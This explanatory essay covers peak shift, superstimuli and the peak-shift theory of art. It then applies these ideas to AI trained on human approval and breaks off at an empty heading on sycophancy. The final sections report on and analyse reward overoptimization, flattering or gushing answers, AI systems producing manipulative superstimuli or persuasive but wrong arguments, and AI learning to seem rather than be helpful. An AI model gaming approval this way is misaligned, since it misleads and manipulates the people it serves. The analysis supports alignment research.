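# Peak shift, superstimuli and AI trained on human approval

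## What did Hanson find in 1959, and why does the peak move?

After an animal learns to respond to a rewarded stimulus and not to a similar unrewarded one, it often responds most to a third stimulus that differs more from the unrewarded one than the rewarded one does. This is called peak shift. A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, draws a stronger response than the natural or trained stimulus it resembles. The idea comes from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's work on instinct. A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human comparisons of AI outputs to predict which output people will prefer. Developers use its scores to train other AI systems.

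Peak shift, superstimuli and AI trained on human approval are discussed together because each involves an evaluator (an animal, a person or a model) that learned or evolved to judge a limited range of examples and may respond most strongly to something outside that range. If a pigeon can prefer a color more extreme than the one that earned it food, a human rater might prefer answers that exaggerate the qualities that deserved approval, and an AI system trained to win approval would then produce those answers. How well the comparison holds depends partly on what the pigeons did.

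### Hanson's pigeons

Psychologists write S+ for the stimulus in whose presence responding is rewarded during training, and S− for the stimulus in whose presence it is not. The generalization gradient is the curve of response strength over a range of stimuli, including ones the animal never met in training. Measuring a whole gradient in a single animal became practical in 1956, when Guttman and Kalish trained pigeons to peck a lit key for food that arrived at unpredictable intervals. Pigeons trained this way keep pecking long after the food stops, so an experimenter can switch the food off and present many colors in mixed order. Psychologists call this a test in extinction. Because no color brings food during the test, the birds cannot learn from food to favor a new one.

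H. M. Hanson used this method in work published briefly in 1957 and at length in 1959. The S+ was a yellowish-green light of 550 nanometers (nm). Four groups of pigeons, 24 birds in all, learned to peck at the S+ but not at an S−, which was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm depending on the group. A control group learned only to peck at the S+. Hanson then tested the birds on 13 wavelengths.

The control birds pecked most at 550 nm, as expected. Of the 24 birds given discrimination training, 21 pecked most at a shorter wavelength, on the side away from the S−, according to *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training* (Gray, 1970), a thesis that reviews Hanson's results. The average gradient for each of the four groups peaked at 540 nm. These peaks were also taller than the control group's, which is hard to account for with the standard explanation.

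Livesey and McLaren (2009) point out in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* that the birds responded much less at 530 nm and shorter wavelengths than at 540 nm. So the birds had not learned "the shorter the better", although that rule would have fitted everything they saw in training.

### Spence's subtraction

The standard explanation comes from Kenneth Spence, who proposed in 1937 that reward builds up a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at the S+ and spreads to similar stimuli. Non-reward builds up an opposing tendency, called inhibition, which is strongest at the S− and spreads in the same way. The animal's response to any stimulus depends on the excitation at that stimulus minus the inhibition. The S+ has the most excitation, but it is close enough to the S− to have a good deal of inhibition too. A stimulus just beyond the S+, on the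 side away from the S−, has slightly less excitation but much less inhibition, so the animal can respond to it more strongly than to the S+.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose both tendencies follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves with a standard deviation of 15 nm. Excitation has height 1 and centers on 550 nm; inhibition has height 0.6 and centers on 560 nm. The net response at wavelength x is then

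exp(−(x − 550)² / 450) − 0.6 × exp(−(x − 560)² / 450).

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 544 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 550 (S+) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 560 (S−) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The peak has moved about 6 nm away from the S−. It cannot move far, because the excitation came from training at 550 nm and fades with distance from that wavelength. If the S− is at 590 nm instead, the excitation and inhibition curves hardly overlap, and the peak shifts by less than 1 nm, to just above 549 nm.

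Hanson drew several predictions from Spence's model, with mixed results. As predicted, the gradient steepened on the side of the S−, responding at the S− fell to nearly nothing, and the peak moved in the expected direction. Gray remarks that the near absence of responding at the S− is close to true by definition once a bird has mastered the discrimination. Hanson also predicted a larger shift the closer the S− lay to the S+, and regarded the data as supporting this. Gray disagrees because all four average gradients peaked at 540 nm. Subtracting inhibition from excitation does not always produce the predicted pattern either. In the invented example, an S− at 555 nm gives a slightly smaller shift than one at 560 nm, because inhibition that lies almost on top of excitation lowers the whole curve more than it tilts it. In *Generalization of color by chickens*, Baddeley, Osorio and Jones (2007)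 similarly found that chicks' preferences shifted less after a fine color discrimination than after a coarse one. They argue that experience sets the scale on which an animal judges differences, and that Bayesian inference describes this well.

The group with its S− at 590 nm is harder to fit. On Gray's reading, its responding peaked at 540 nm, like that of the other groups, but the example predicts almost no shift. Doubling the width of both curves would move the predicted peak to about 542 nm. But with curves that wide and the S− at 560 nm, the net response at 530 nm would still be over 90 percent of the peak, whereas Hanson found that the birds' responding fell steeply there.

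Spence's model gives some account of where the peak moves, but it gets the peak's height wrong. Subtracting inhibition can only lower the response curve. In the example, excitation alone reaches 1.00 and the net response never gets above 0.58, so birds with discrimination training should peck less than birds that never saw an S−. Hanson's pecked more. Psychologists call this increase behavioral contrast, and Martindale (1999), in *Peak shift, prototypicality and aesthetic preference*, treats it as a separate phenomenon that happens to accompany peak shift. Martindale passes on Stephen Grossberg's suggestion that a layer of cortex tends to keep its total activity constant, so that suppression in one place raises activity in another.

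More direct tests have given the model moderate support. The thesis *Excitation, Inhibition, and Discrimination Learning in a Free-Operant Avoidance Situation* reports gradients of excitation and inhibition along tone frequency and compares their sum with the gradient of a separate group of pigeons that had learned to tell two tones apart. The sum had the right shape but underpredicted how far responding moved away from the S−. The model also predicts no shift when there is an S− on each side of the S+, because their effects should cancel. *When time matters* describes experiments with that design, in which no shift appeared.

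In the 1974 dissertation *Generalization and Decision Theory*, Collins questioned what the curves measure. Collins timed the gaps between pecks and found that pigeons shown an in-between color switched between their usual S+ rhythm and long pauses, rather than pecking at a middling speed. Averaging the two produced the smooth gradient. On this view, the peak is the color at which a bird spends the most time in its S+ rhythm, and the bird is in effect deciding, moment by moment, whether the color counts as the S+. Collins thought behavioral contrast might work the same way, though the evidence for that was equivocal.

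### When the shift fails to appear

Peak shift occurs only when the S+ and S− are similar. In Martindale's illustration, a rat that learns to respond to a 1000 Hz tone will show a shift (to about 1010 Hz) if the S− is 950 Hz, but none if it is 500 Hz. How similar they must be seems to vary, given Hanson's 590 nm group. Gray's survey of the early literature lists two more conditions. The stimuli must alternate, since Honig found no shift when pigeons saw them side by side, and the animal must end up responding to them at different rates. When Yarczower and colleagues arranged the rewards so that pigeons pecked about equally fast at both, the shift disappeared.

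In the most interesting exception, Herbert Terrace introduced the S− for two seconds at a time and gradually lengthened the presentations, so that pigeons learned the discrimination with few or no pecks at the S−. These birds showed no peak shift. Terrace later found that the shift also wears off in birds that learn the ordinary way. Of the four pigeons in that study, all showed the shift after 30 sessions of discrimination training, two after 45 and only one after 60. The sample is tiny, but the direction is clear enough.

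A natural reading is that the peak shifts away from the S− only while the bird finds the S− unpleasant, and that the S− becomes unpleasant when the bird pecks at it and gets nothing. Consistent with this, Grusec found in 1968 that pigeons that had learned without errors showed a peak shift after they received electric shocks in the presence of the S−. So another source of aversion to the S− can cause the shift without unrewarded pecks.

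The effect is also less certain to carry over from color to other dimensions than textbook accounts imply. Rats have shown it with tones, and two groups of researchers found it in pigeons with tilted lines. But when Gray tried to repeat Hanson's experiment with a vertical line as the S+ and lines tilted by 30, 45 or 60 degrees as the S−, none of the 15 pigeons in the three discrimination groups showed a shift, though behavioral contrast did appear. Three earlier studies with tilted lines, one of them Gray's own, had also failed to find it. Gray worried that because journals rarely print failures, nobody can say how often the effect fails to appear. Later work has made peak shift look much more reliable overall, and Livesey and McLaren call it widely and consistently reported in animals, but the line-tilt failures are a reason not to assume it occurs on untested dimensions.

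### People, and the rules they find

People complicate these findings because they can notice the rule that pigeons miss. In most experiments where people sort simple stimuli such as tones, weights or patches of brightness into two categories, their accuracy keeps rising toward the ends of the range, as it should if they are thinking "brighter means left". A gradient that keeps climbing as far as anyone tests is called monotonic. Hanson's gradients were bounded, meaning that they rose to a peak near the S+ and fell beyond it.

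Livesey and McLaren tried to get a bounded gradient from people by making the rule hard to spot. In their first experiment, 32 participants learned to press one key for a shade of green and another key for a very slightly bluer shade. Each color was the S+ for its own key and the S− for the other. Unrelated patterns appeared between the colors to prevent direct comparison, and by the end of training participants were right only about two-thirds of the time. They then responded to 15 hues from greenish yellow to greenish blue, without feedback. In the first third of this test, accuracy was highest three steps out from the training colors and declined toward the extremes, which is a peak shift. By the last third, the gradient was monotonic, with no decline toward the extremes.

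The most likely explanation was that the test itself revealed how the colors differed, since anyone who sees the whole range can tell that it runs from yellow to blue. A second experiment, with a narrower range from green to cyan, therefore ended with a question about what difference participants had noticed between the two training colors. Of the 74 who had learned the task well enough to be included, 42 described the difference correctly, and their gradients were monotonic from the start. The other 32, who named a wrong difference or none, began with a peak shift and lost it as the test went on.

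The questionnaire came after the test, so some of the 42 may have worked out the difference late. That would blur the contrast between the groups, but it still appeared. The first experiment alone is weaker evidence, because when Livesey and McLaren removed the 13 people who had barely learned the task, the pattern remained but was no longer statistically significant.

They conclude that people generalize by physical similarity, much as pigeons do, until they have a rule they can state, which then takes over. In *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization*, Lee, Hayes and Lovibond (2019) suggest that if some participants go by similarity to the S+ and others by a relational rule such as "bluer", the average of the two groups can look peak-shifted even when few individuals show a shift. In a causal judgment task and a fear-conditioning task, they found that people's gradients closely matched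 the rules they reported using.

People can also show peak shift in involuntary responses. Dunsmoor and LaBar (2013) conditioned people to fear one blue-green color and not another, and measured their skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The fear response skewed away from the safe color, toward green when the safe color was bluer and toward blue when it was greener. The training also changed how the feared color looked. People whose safe color was bluer more often called the feared color green. Some apparent shifts in preference may therefore be shifts in perception.

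Any argument from peak shift to exaggeration in general depends heavily on which of the two shapes a gradient has. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed evidence from insects to humans and found that the shape depends mostly on the kind of dimension along which stimuli vary. When a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, as a change of hue does, the gradient peaks close to familiar stimuli, and the response at the peak is not much stronger than the response to those stimuli. When a change adds intensity, as with a louder sound or a brighter light, the gradient is often monotonic, and some unfamiliar stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than any familiar one.

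Hanson's result is an example of a bounded gradient. The pigeons strongly preferred 540 nm to the S+ at 550 nm, but this preference covered only 10 nm of a visible spectrum about 300 nm wide. Someone looking for the light that made them peck most would have had to stop just past the S+.

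## Is peak shift the same as a superstimulus, and does it explain art?

The animals Niko Tinbergen studied often preferred stimuli much further from the familiar ones than Hanson's pigeons did. Tinbergen and his students offered nesting birds plaster eggs in various sizes and markings, and most birds preferred eggs that were larger, more vividly colored and more boldly marked than their own. Some small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with gray dapples chose a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off it.

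Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot near the tip of the parent's yellow bill. In Tinbergen's tests, they pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands than at an accurate three-dimensional model of the parent's head. Tinbergen also showed male grayling butterflies dummy females in different shades of gray. The darker the dummy, the more often the males flew after it.

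Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz thought that animals inherited these responses. In their view, an "innate releasing mechanism" sets off a behavior when the animal meets a simple cue, and an artificial object can supply more of that cue than natural objects do. Peak shift, in contrast, comes from training with reward and non-reward. Ethologists studied superstimuli and psychologists studied peak shift, with different methods and vocabularies.

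### A single score for both effects

Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (1999), proposed a way to treat the two effects together. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell in a sense organ, on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare two stimuli, they multiply the activations receptor by receptor and add up the products. They call the total the overlap; in geometry it is the scalar product. If an animal responds to s+ and not to s−, its tendency to respond to any other stimulus s depends on

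d(s) = s·s+ − s·s−.

A higher score means a stronger response, but the score only ranks stimuli and does not give response rates. The formula is the same whether the animal learned its response to s+ or inherited it.

Suppose a sense organ has two receptors. The S+ activates the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.4, and the S− does the reverse.

| Stimulus | Overlap with s+ | Overlap with s− | d(s) |
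|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6), the S− | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| (0.6, 0.4), the S+ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| (1.0, 0.0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The stimulus (0.9, 0.1), which the animal has never encountered, scores four times as high as the S+. The score here is 0.2 times the difference between the two activations, so it keeps rising as that difference grows, until the receptors reach their limits.

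Changes in intensity work like this because turning up a sound or a light moves the activations along a straight line. In a 1975 experiment, Huff and colleagues rewarded one group of rats for responding to noise at 78 decibels but not at 87, and another group for the reverse. In both groups the gradient rose from the S− toward the S+, so it rose toward quiet in the rats that had learned to respond to the quieter noise.

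A change of wavelength follows a curved path. As the color of a light changes, some receptors respond more and others less, and the total stays roughly constant. Each receptor responds most to one wavelength, and its activation falls once the light moves past it, so the score rises past the S+ and then drops. This is how Ghirlanda and Enquist explain why some gradients keep climbing and others peak near the familiar stimulus.

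With many evenly spaced receptors, each with a bell-shaped sensitivity curve, the overlap between two wavelengths is a bell-shaped function of the distance between them. The score is then Spence's subtraction with two curves of equal height. Suppose those curves have a standard deviation of 15 nm, with the S+ at 550 nm and the S− at 560 nm. The score is then 0.20 at the S+, 0.39 at 540 nm and 0.11 at 520 nm, so the peak is where Hanson found it. But the 15 nm is arbitrary, and with an S− at 590 nm the peak would still move by only about 1 nm, so Hanson's most distant group remains hard to explain.

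The score also implies that an animal should respond least to a stimulus beyond the S−, not to the S− itself. Experimenters rarely see this because responding near the S− is already close to zero. Guttman got around this problem in 1965 by rewarding six pigeons for pecking at 19 colors before training them to tell 550 nm from 560 nm. The lowest point of their gradient did lie beyond the S−. However, the score cannot explain why gradients for tilted lines look like gradients for color, because lines at different angles overlap only near their centers.

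To extend the theory to inherited responses, we have to identify the S−. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that for a nesting bird it is the background of the nest. Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles, but Koehler and Zagarus found in 1937 that the birds preferred white dummies with black speckles, which contrast more strongly with sand or gravel. Ghirlanda and Enquist call their interpretation provisional because Koehler and Zagarus did not test other dummies. If it is right, plovers should also prefer a normal egg to a plain one that nearly matches the nest, which could be tested.

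The distinction between learned and inherited preferences is less clear in zebra finches. Young finches learn from their parents what each sex looks like. Males then prefer a beak color shifted from their mother's, away from their father's. This preference has the form of a peak shift, but it comes from family life rather than laboratory training.

In their 2003 review, Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between the biases researchers call peak shift and those they call supernormal stimulation, and found similar patterns in learned and inherited responses. The evidence is mostly the similar shape of the gradients. That similarity makes a common explanation attractive, but two nervous systems could produce the same curve in different ways.

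The terms are still not interchangeable. A shifted peak always involves a superstimulus, because the animal responds more to the new stimulus than to the one it trained on, but a superstimulus does not need an S−. In the two-receptor example, the stimulus (0.9, 0.6) has the same pattern as the S+ and is 1.5 times as strong. Its overlap with the S+ is 0.78, while the overlap of the S+ with itself is 0.52, so the animal responds more to the stronger stimulus even if it has never learned to avoid anything. Peak shift is also usually modest. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes it as a "directional, but limited" preference for or avoidance of unusual stimuli.

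### Art as caricature

The best-known attempt to explain art by peak shift treats peak shift and superstimuli as the same idea. In *The Science of Art* (1999), Ramachandran and Hirstein proposed eight "laws of artistic experience" and put peak shift first. They begin with a rat that is rewarded for choosing a rectangle with sides in the ratio 3:2, but not for choosing a square. They write that the rat will respond even more to a longer, thinner rectangle, such as one with a ratio of 4:1. They infer that the rat has learned a rule, rectangularity, rather than a prototype.

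Martindale replies in *Peak shift, prototypicality and aesthetic preference* that this rat experiment is hypothetical and would probably not produce a peak shift, because the shapes are too different. Martindale adds that this does not damage the main point. The chick experiments by Baddeley and colleagues suggest that how similar the stimuli must be is less settled than Martindale implies. But the rat experiment does seem to be an illustration and not a result. *Extreme Function*, a later popular account in Scientific American, introduces it with "imagine, for argument's sake".

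The inference about rules is a bigger problem. Hanson's pigeons showed peak shift without following a rule, and people tend to stop showing it once they find a rule. If a rat had learned "the more oblong the better", that would be rule learning, which is a rival explanation to peak shift. Mangan, in *It Don't Mean a Thing If It Ain't Got That Swing*, suggests that the rat might instead like the 4:1 rectangle because it is new. The psychologist D. E. Berlyne had found that moderate departures from a familiar stimulus are rewarding and extreme ones unpleasant.

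From the rat, Ramachandran and Hirstein move to caricature. A cartoonist drawing Richard Nixon, they suggest, unconsciously subtracts the average face from Nixon's and amplifies the difference. For any measurement of the face, this means

caricature = average + k × (face − average),

where k is greater than 1. If the average nose were 50 mm long and Nixon's were 60 mm, a k of 1.5 would give the drawing a nose of 65 mm. The result looks more like Nixon than Nixon does.

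They extend this to art in general with the aphorism "All art is caricature", which they say is not literally true but is true "surprisingly often". Their main example is a bronze of the goddess Parvati from the Chola period in southern India, with very full hips and breasts and a narrow waist. In their view, the sculptor exaggerated the differences between female and male figures beyond those of any real woman, and so made a superstimulus. They find the same kind of exaggeration in posture and color. The sculptor of a dancer exaggerates the differences between female and male posture, and Boucher exaggerates the pink of the skin. Van Gogh's sunflowers may excite the brain's color memories of sunflowers more than real ones do.

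One objection is that viewers often cannot tell what a picture is supposed to exaggerate. Ramachandran and Hirstein reply that the striped stick Tinbergen's gulls responded to does not look like a beak to us either, so cubism might likewise exaggerate basic forms that our visual system responds to but nobody has yet identified. (They describe the stick as brown with red stripes; Tinbergen's needle was red with white bands.) If gulls had an art gallery, they write, the stick would hang in it as a Picasso. This reply makes the theory very hard to refute, because any picture that people like could count as a caricature of some unknown feature.

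Some accounts of where peak shift came from also replace the discrimination experiments with the gull studies. Chatterjee and Vartanian (2014), for example, write that the principle "emerged from Tinbergen's observations of seagull chicks".

It is also unclear what serves as the S− when people look at art. For Nixon it is the average face, and for Parvati it is the male body, but nobody has trained viewers to expect no reward from men's bodies. If the shift depends on finding the S− unpleasant, as Terrace's work with pigeons suggests, then an exaggerated female figure should appeal most to people who find male figures unpleasant, which Ramachandran and Hirstein do not suggest.

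### What the theory leaves out

Tyler (1999), in *Is Art Lawful?*, asks a similar question about direction. To exaggerate, an artist has to move away from some reference point, and it is hard to say what that would be for a landscape or a scene of people at work. Tyler thinks the theory fits Baroque and Rococo painting well, with its muscular gods and delicate goddesses, but not Renaissance painting. In Raphael's *Madonna of the Meadows*, and in the many versions of the madonna and child, painters seem to have sought the typical form of their subject, and the *Mona Lisa* is almost androgynous.

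Mangan argues more generally that art does not need distortion, since Vermeer's paintings and the Buddhas of the Gandhara school move people through their realism. Distortion is not enough to make art either, or "we would decorate the world with fun-house mirrors". Many newspaper cartoonists can exaggerate a face competently, but their drawings are not usually better art than realistic sketches. Ramachandran and Hirstein partly concede this. They say that their laws cannot be used to distinguish tacky art from genuine art, and that nobody can claim to have understood art until someone can make that distinction.

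The art historian Ernst Gombrich wrote in *Concerning 'The Science of Art'* that a brief visit to a great museum would show how few of the exhibits obey Ramachandran's laws. The philosopher John Hyman, quoted in *Critical remarks about art in the brain*, objects that Ramachandran picks examples to illustrate his generalization rather than test it. That seems right about the 1999 paper. Costa and Corazza did better in 2006, when they compared 776 artistic portraits from across the history of art with photographs of people of the same sex and age. The eyes and lips in the portraits were larger and rounder. This is good evidence that portrait artists exaggerate some features that people find attractive, but it does not show that they exaggerate what is distinctive about the sitter, as a caricature does. Flattery would explain the result as well as peak shift does.

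Ramachandran has answered such criticism mainly by narrowing the claim. In a 2003 BBC lecture, he estimated that culture drives 90 percent of art and said he was interested in the universal 10 percent. He told Freeman (2004), in *Astute critic or just a philistine caricature?*, that "laws of aesthetics" would be a better name than laws of art, because "art" can now mean almost anything. He also said he meant the ideas to be playful and to invite disagreement. The narrower claim avoids the objection that much art contains no exaggeration, but it still implies that, other things being equal, people should enjoy exaggerated versions of things more than accurate ones.

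### Tests with faces

Ramachandran and Hirstein proposed testing this by measuring skin conductance. A larger response to a caricature or outline drawing of Nixon than to a photograph of him would be evidence for peak shift. As a control, they would show photographs distorted to look merely strange. They also suggested finding a cell in a monkey's brain that responds to a particular face and checking whether a caricature of that face makes it fire more.

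Freeman reports that Ramachandran found stronger skin responses to caricatures of politicians and nude women than to photographs of the same subjects, whichever the viewers said they preferred. The article gives no numbers and does not mention the control. The comparison is also flawed, because a drawing differs from a photograph in more than exaggeration. Another of the eight laws holds that outlines are effective because they remove distracting detail, so even an accurate outline drawing, which contains no peak shift, might produce a stronger response than a photograph. A fairer test would compare an exaggerated photograph with an accurate one.

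*The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces* describes that test. The researchers used software to caricature photographs of celebrities and asked people how appealing the images were. Appeal fell steadily as the exaggeration increased, regardless of how well people knew the celebrity. The participants also did a peak-shift task with a simple shape, and their results did not correlate with how caricaturing affected their judgments of the faces. This is strong evidence against the aesthetic claim, at least for faces.

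Caricature is a much better account of recognition. *Identification and ratings of caricatures* reports that people identified computer-drawn caricatures of familiar faces faster than accurate line drawings. Humphreys, Avidan and Behrmann, in *An fMRI study of the effects of caricaturing faces*, call it a widely replicated finding that people accept caricatures as good likenesses. People reject "anticaricatures", which move a face toward the average by as much as caricatures move it away.

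The brain may store a face's features directly rather than as differences from an average face. Rhodes (1998), in *Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes*, tested these two possibilities with famous faces, newly learned faces and simple shapes, using "lateral" distortions as well as caricatures and anticaricatures. The results favored direct storage. On this view, a caricature is easy to recognize because it is distinctive, so people are less likely to confuse it with another face. Something like peak shift could still be involved, since a distinctive face differs greatly from the alternatives.

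The evidence from the brain is mixed. Recordings from monkeys support the idea that face-selective areas respond more as a face moves away from the average. But scans of people looking at faces that ranged from average to heavily caricatured showed no consistent change in the average response of those areas. In the right fusiform face area, a region specialized for faces, the pattern of activity did become more consistent as the caricature grew stronger. These recordings and scans don't measure liking, and the celebrity photographs suggest that a face can become more recognizable and less attractive at the same time.

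### Superstimuli in a species with culture

Some evolutionary psychologists apply the idea of a superstimulus beyond art, to junk food, pornography and television. De Block and Du Laing (2011), in *Amusing Ourselves to Death?*, object that most of this literature relies on Lorenz and Tinbergen's early and undeveloped framework. Its account of superstimuli depended on notions that ethologists have since largely abandoned, such as the innate releasing mechanism. De Block and Du Laing want to connect the human cases to more recent work on how animals select stimuli.

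De Block and Du Laing also argue that exploiting a bias in a cultural species differs substantially from exploiting one in other animals, which limits how far social scientists can use the concept. People make many of the things that appeal to them and teach one another what to enjoy and what to avoid, whereas a gull chick cannot make itself a striped needle or learn from other gulls to distrust one. A person's strong response to a product may therefore owe as much to upbringing or fashion as to an inherited bias. Even the standard example, sugary and fatty food, is doubtful. De Block and Du Laing note that people may overeat it because of the mechanisms that control appetite, not because they prefer whatever is sweetest or fattest.

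## Why would training an AI on human approval produce superstimuli?

The argument that AI trained on human approval will produce superstimuli has four premises:

1. Over the range of things people were used to judging, their approval was a fair guide to value.
2. An optimizer searches outside that range.
3. Approval keeps rising there.
4. Value does not.

If all four conditions hold, the optimizer will tend to find outputs that people favor more than the outputs deserve. Nobody has to intend this, and the optimizer does not have to be an AI.

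In Yudkowsky's *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), the optimizer is the market. A candy bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food hunter-gatherers could find, and Yudkowsky describes it as a point that "wasn't in the training dataset" of human taste. Tastiness used to go with healthiness, but food companies can now make food tastier without making it healthier. They have a weaker incentive to improve health because people cannot taste it. Competition keeps companies searching for stronger stimuli. Yudkowsky guesses that a company that makes its video game 5 percent more addictive might take half of a competitor's customers. People can refuse, but refusing takes effort, and human willpower evolved to deal with weaker temptations.

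Wei Dai applied similar reasoning to AI in a post listed on the Alignment Forum's *Superstimuli* page. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Even an AI built to help people might offer them options that are irresistible to parts of their motivation, or arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. An AI that tried to work out what people most want could in effect be searching for inputs that make human judgment fail.

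People can protect themselves to some extent by reasoning about unfamiliar situations and noticing when a quick reaction is misleading them. But explicit reasoning can also lead them to extend a preference further than they otherwise would. In Livesey and McLaren's color experiments, the people who had worked out the rule were the ones whose response gradients kept rising to the end of the range. Similarly, a rater who has adopted the rule "warmer answers are better" might keep applying it to answers that are much too warm.

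*Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) describes optimizers that work directly on an evaluator's responses. Researchers take a neural network trained to label photographs and choose one of its artificial neurons. Starting from random noise or a photograph, they repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Evans compares the resulting images to superstimuli because they look quite unlike the training photographs and activate the network intensely. Evans hypothesizes that artists do something similar to viewers by trial and error, sometimes over generations, as when medieval painters made small changes to earlier Madonnas. Evans uses the idea to explain how people make and understand art, and does not argue that the results are bad for anyone.

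Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, worries about deliberate manipulation and ends by warning of "manipulative superstimuli targeted at us". Sohl-Dickstein sometimes scrolls through Twitter for two hours, even though it only rearranges existing content. An AI that generated video, audio and text to suit one person's online history might be much harder to resist.

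None of these four authors rests the argument on peak shift. Evans cites Ramachandran and Hirstein but writes only of superstimuli.

### The ice-cream argument

Yudkowsky also uses food in an argument about what an AI itself would come to want. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares an AI's goals to human tastes in food. Natural selection favored animals that reproduced, but genes could link pleasure to sweetness more easily than to the concept of nutrition. Humans therefore ended up wanting tasty food, and once they could manufacture it, the tastiest food was unhealthy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems similarly unreliable substitutes for the goals their developers intended. The AI in this argument corresponds to the people who eat the food, whereas in the candy-bar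 argument it would correspond to the confectioner.

The book also argues that these substitutes would be hard to predict. Aliens who knew that humans had evolved to seek sugar, fat and salt might expect us to love raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they would not think of ice cream.

*And it was surprisingly good* (2025) reports that a blogger served this dish, made with rendered fat instead of raw, to other bloggers at an event called Inkhaven. About ten people came and six filled in a survey. Three scored ice cream higher, two scored the bear fat higher, and one gave both 10 out of 10. Each food averaged 8.5. The blogger warns that people who volunteer to eat bear fat are a biased sample, and that they compared it with ice cream from memory. Yudkowsky replied that the dish is not popular in supermarkets and guessed that some tasters were determined to prove him wrong. But bears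 are hard to farm, so the dish's absence from supermarkets is weak evidence about its taste.

The blogger thinks Yudkowsky's argument keeps some merit, because the aliens still could not have named the food that people mass-produce. But they would have been roughly right about the direction, since knowing about sugar, fat and salt was enough to find a dish that these tasters liked.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* also says that training data does not clearly separate answers that help people from answers that make people say they are helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares think that current AI systems are learning to produce the second kind.

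### From comparisons to a reward

The usual way to train an AI on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. They commonly assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which appears in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) in an equivalent form:

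P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 percent chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities. For each pair, training reduces −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), which makes the choices people made more probable under the model.

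The simplest reward model describes each answer by a list of numbers, x, such as its length and its warmth. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Each training step then changes the weights by

step size × (1 − P) × (x_chosen − x_rejected),

where P is the probability that the model currently gives to the person's choice. If the weights start at zero, they build up along the direction that leads from rejected answers to chosen ones, and whatever the two answers have in common cancels out. After a single comparison, the score of a new answer x is proportional to

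x·x_chosen − x·x_rejected.

This has the same form as Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap score, with the chosen answer as the S+ and the rejected answer as the S−. An answer that is further from the rejected answer in the same direction scores higher than the chosen one, even if the raters made no mistakes.

Real reward models are large neural networks that learn their own features, so their scores may level off or fall as a preferred feature increases, whereas a weighted sum would keep rising. The weighted-sum case shows only that a model can learn from comparisons which features people prefer more of without learning how much is too much.

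### Training against the reward

Developers then train the AI to produce answers that score highly. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the AI's original behavior: a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities of the answers have moved from the old ones. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the new probability of an answer y is

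π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the original probability. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the same result, but their β is the inverse of this one. Here, a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose one answer scores 1 point more than another. With β = 0.25, training multiplies its odds against the other answer by about 55. With β = 0.05, it multiplies them by about 485 million.

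An invented example shows how this can affect quality. Suppose answers differ only in warmth, w, which originally follows a bell-shaped curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The learned reward equals w, but the true value of an answer is w − w²/6, which rises until w reaches 3 and then falls as friendliness turns into gushing.

The warmer of two answers is also the better one unless their warmth values add up to more than 6. Among the original answers, the sum exceeds 6 in about one pair in 90,000, so a person who always chose the better answer would almost always choose the warmer one. Training raises the mean warmth by 0.25/β without changing the shape of the distribution.

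| Penalty β | Mean warmth | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.42 |
| 0.17 | 3.0 | 1.46 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 1.29 |
| 0.05 | 6.5 | −0.58 |

Some training makes the answers better, but too much makes them worse than no training at all, even though the reward rises all the way down the table. A warmth of 6.5 is ten standard deviations above the original mean, so the raters would practically never have seen such an answer. Choosing the warmest of 100 original answers would not find one either, because its warmth averages about 2.75, which is below the point where value starts to fall.

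Researchers call this overoptimization, which means pushing a proxy score so far that the quality it stood for stops improving or gets worse. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized AI does get better at earning reward, but the reward was never quite what its developers wanted. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* therefore calls overoptimization a measurement problem, not a generalization problem. That description fits the AI in training, but the reward model may be wrong because it generalizes badly to unfamiliar answers, and this failure resembles peak shift.

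### When training amplifies agreement

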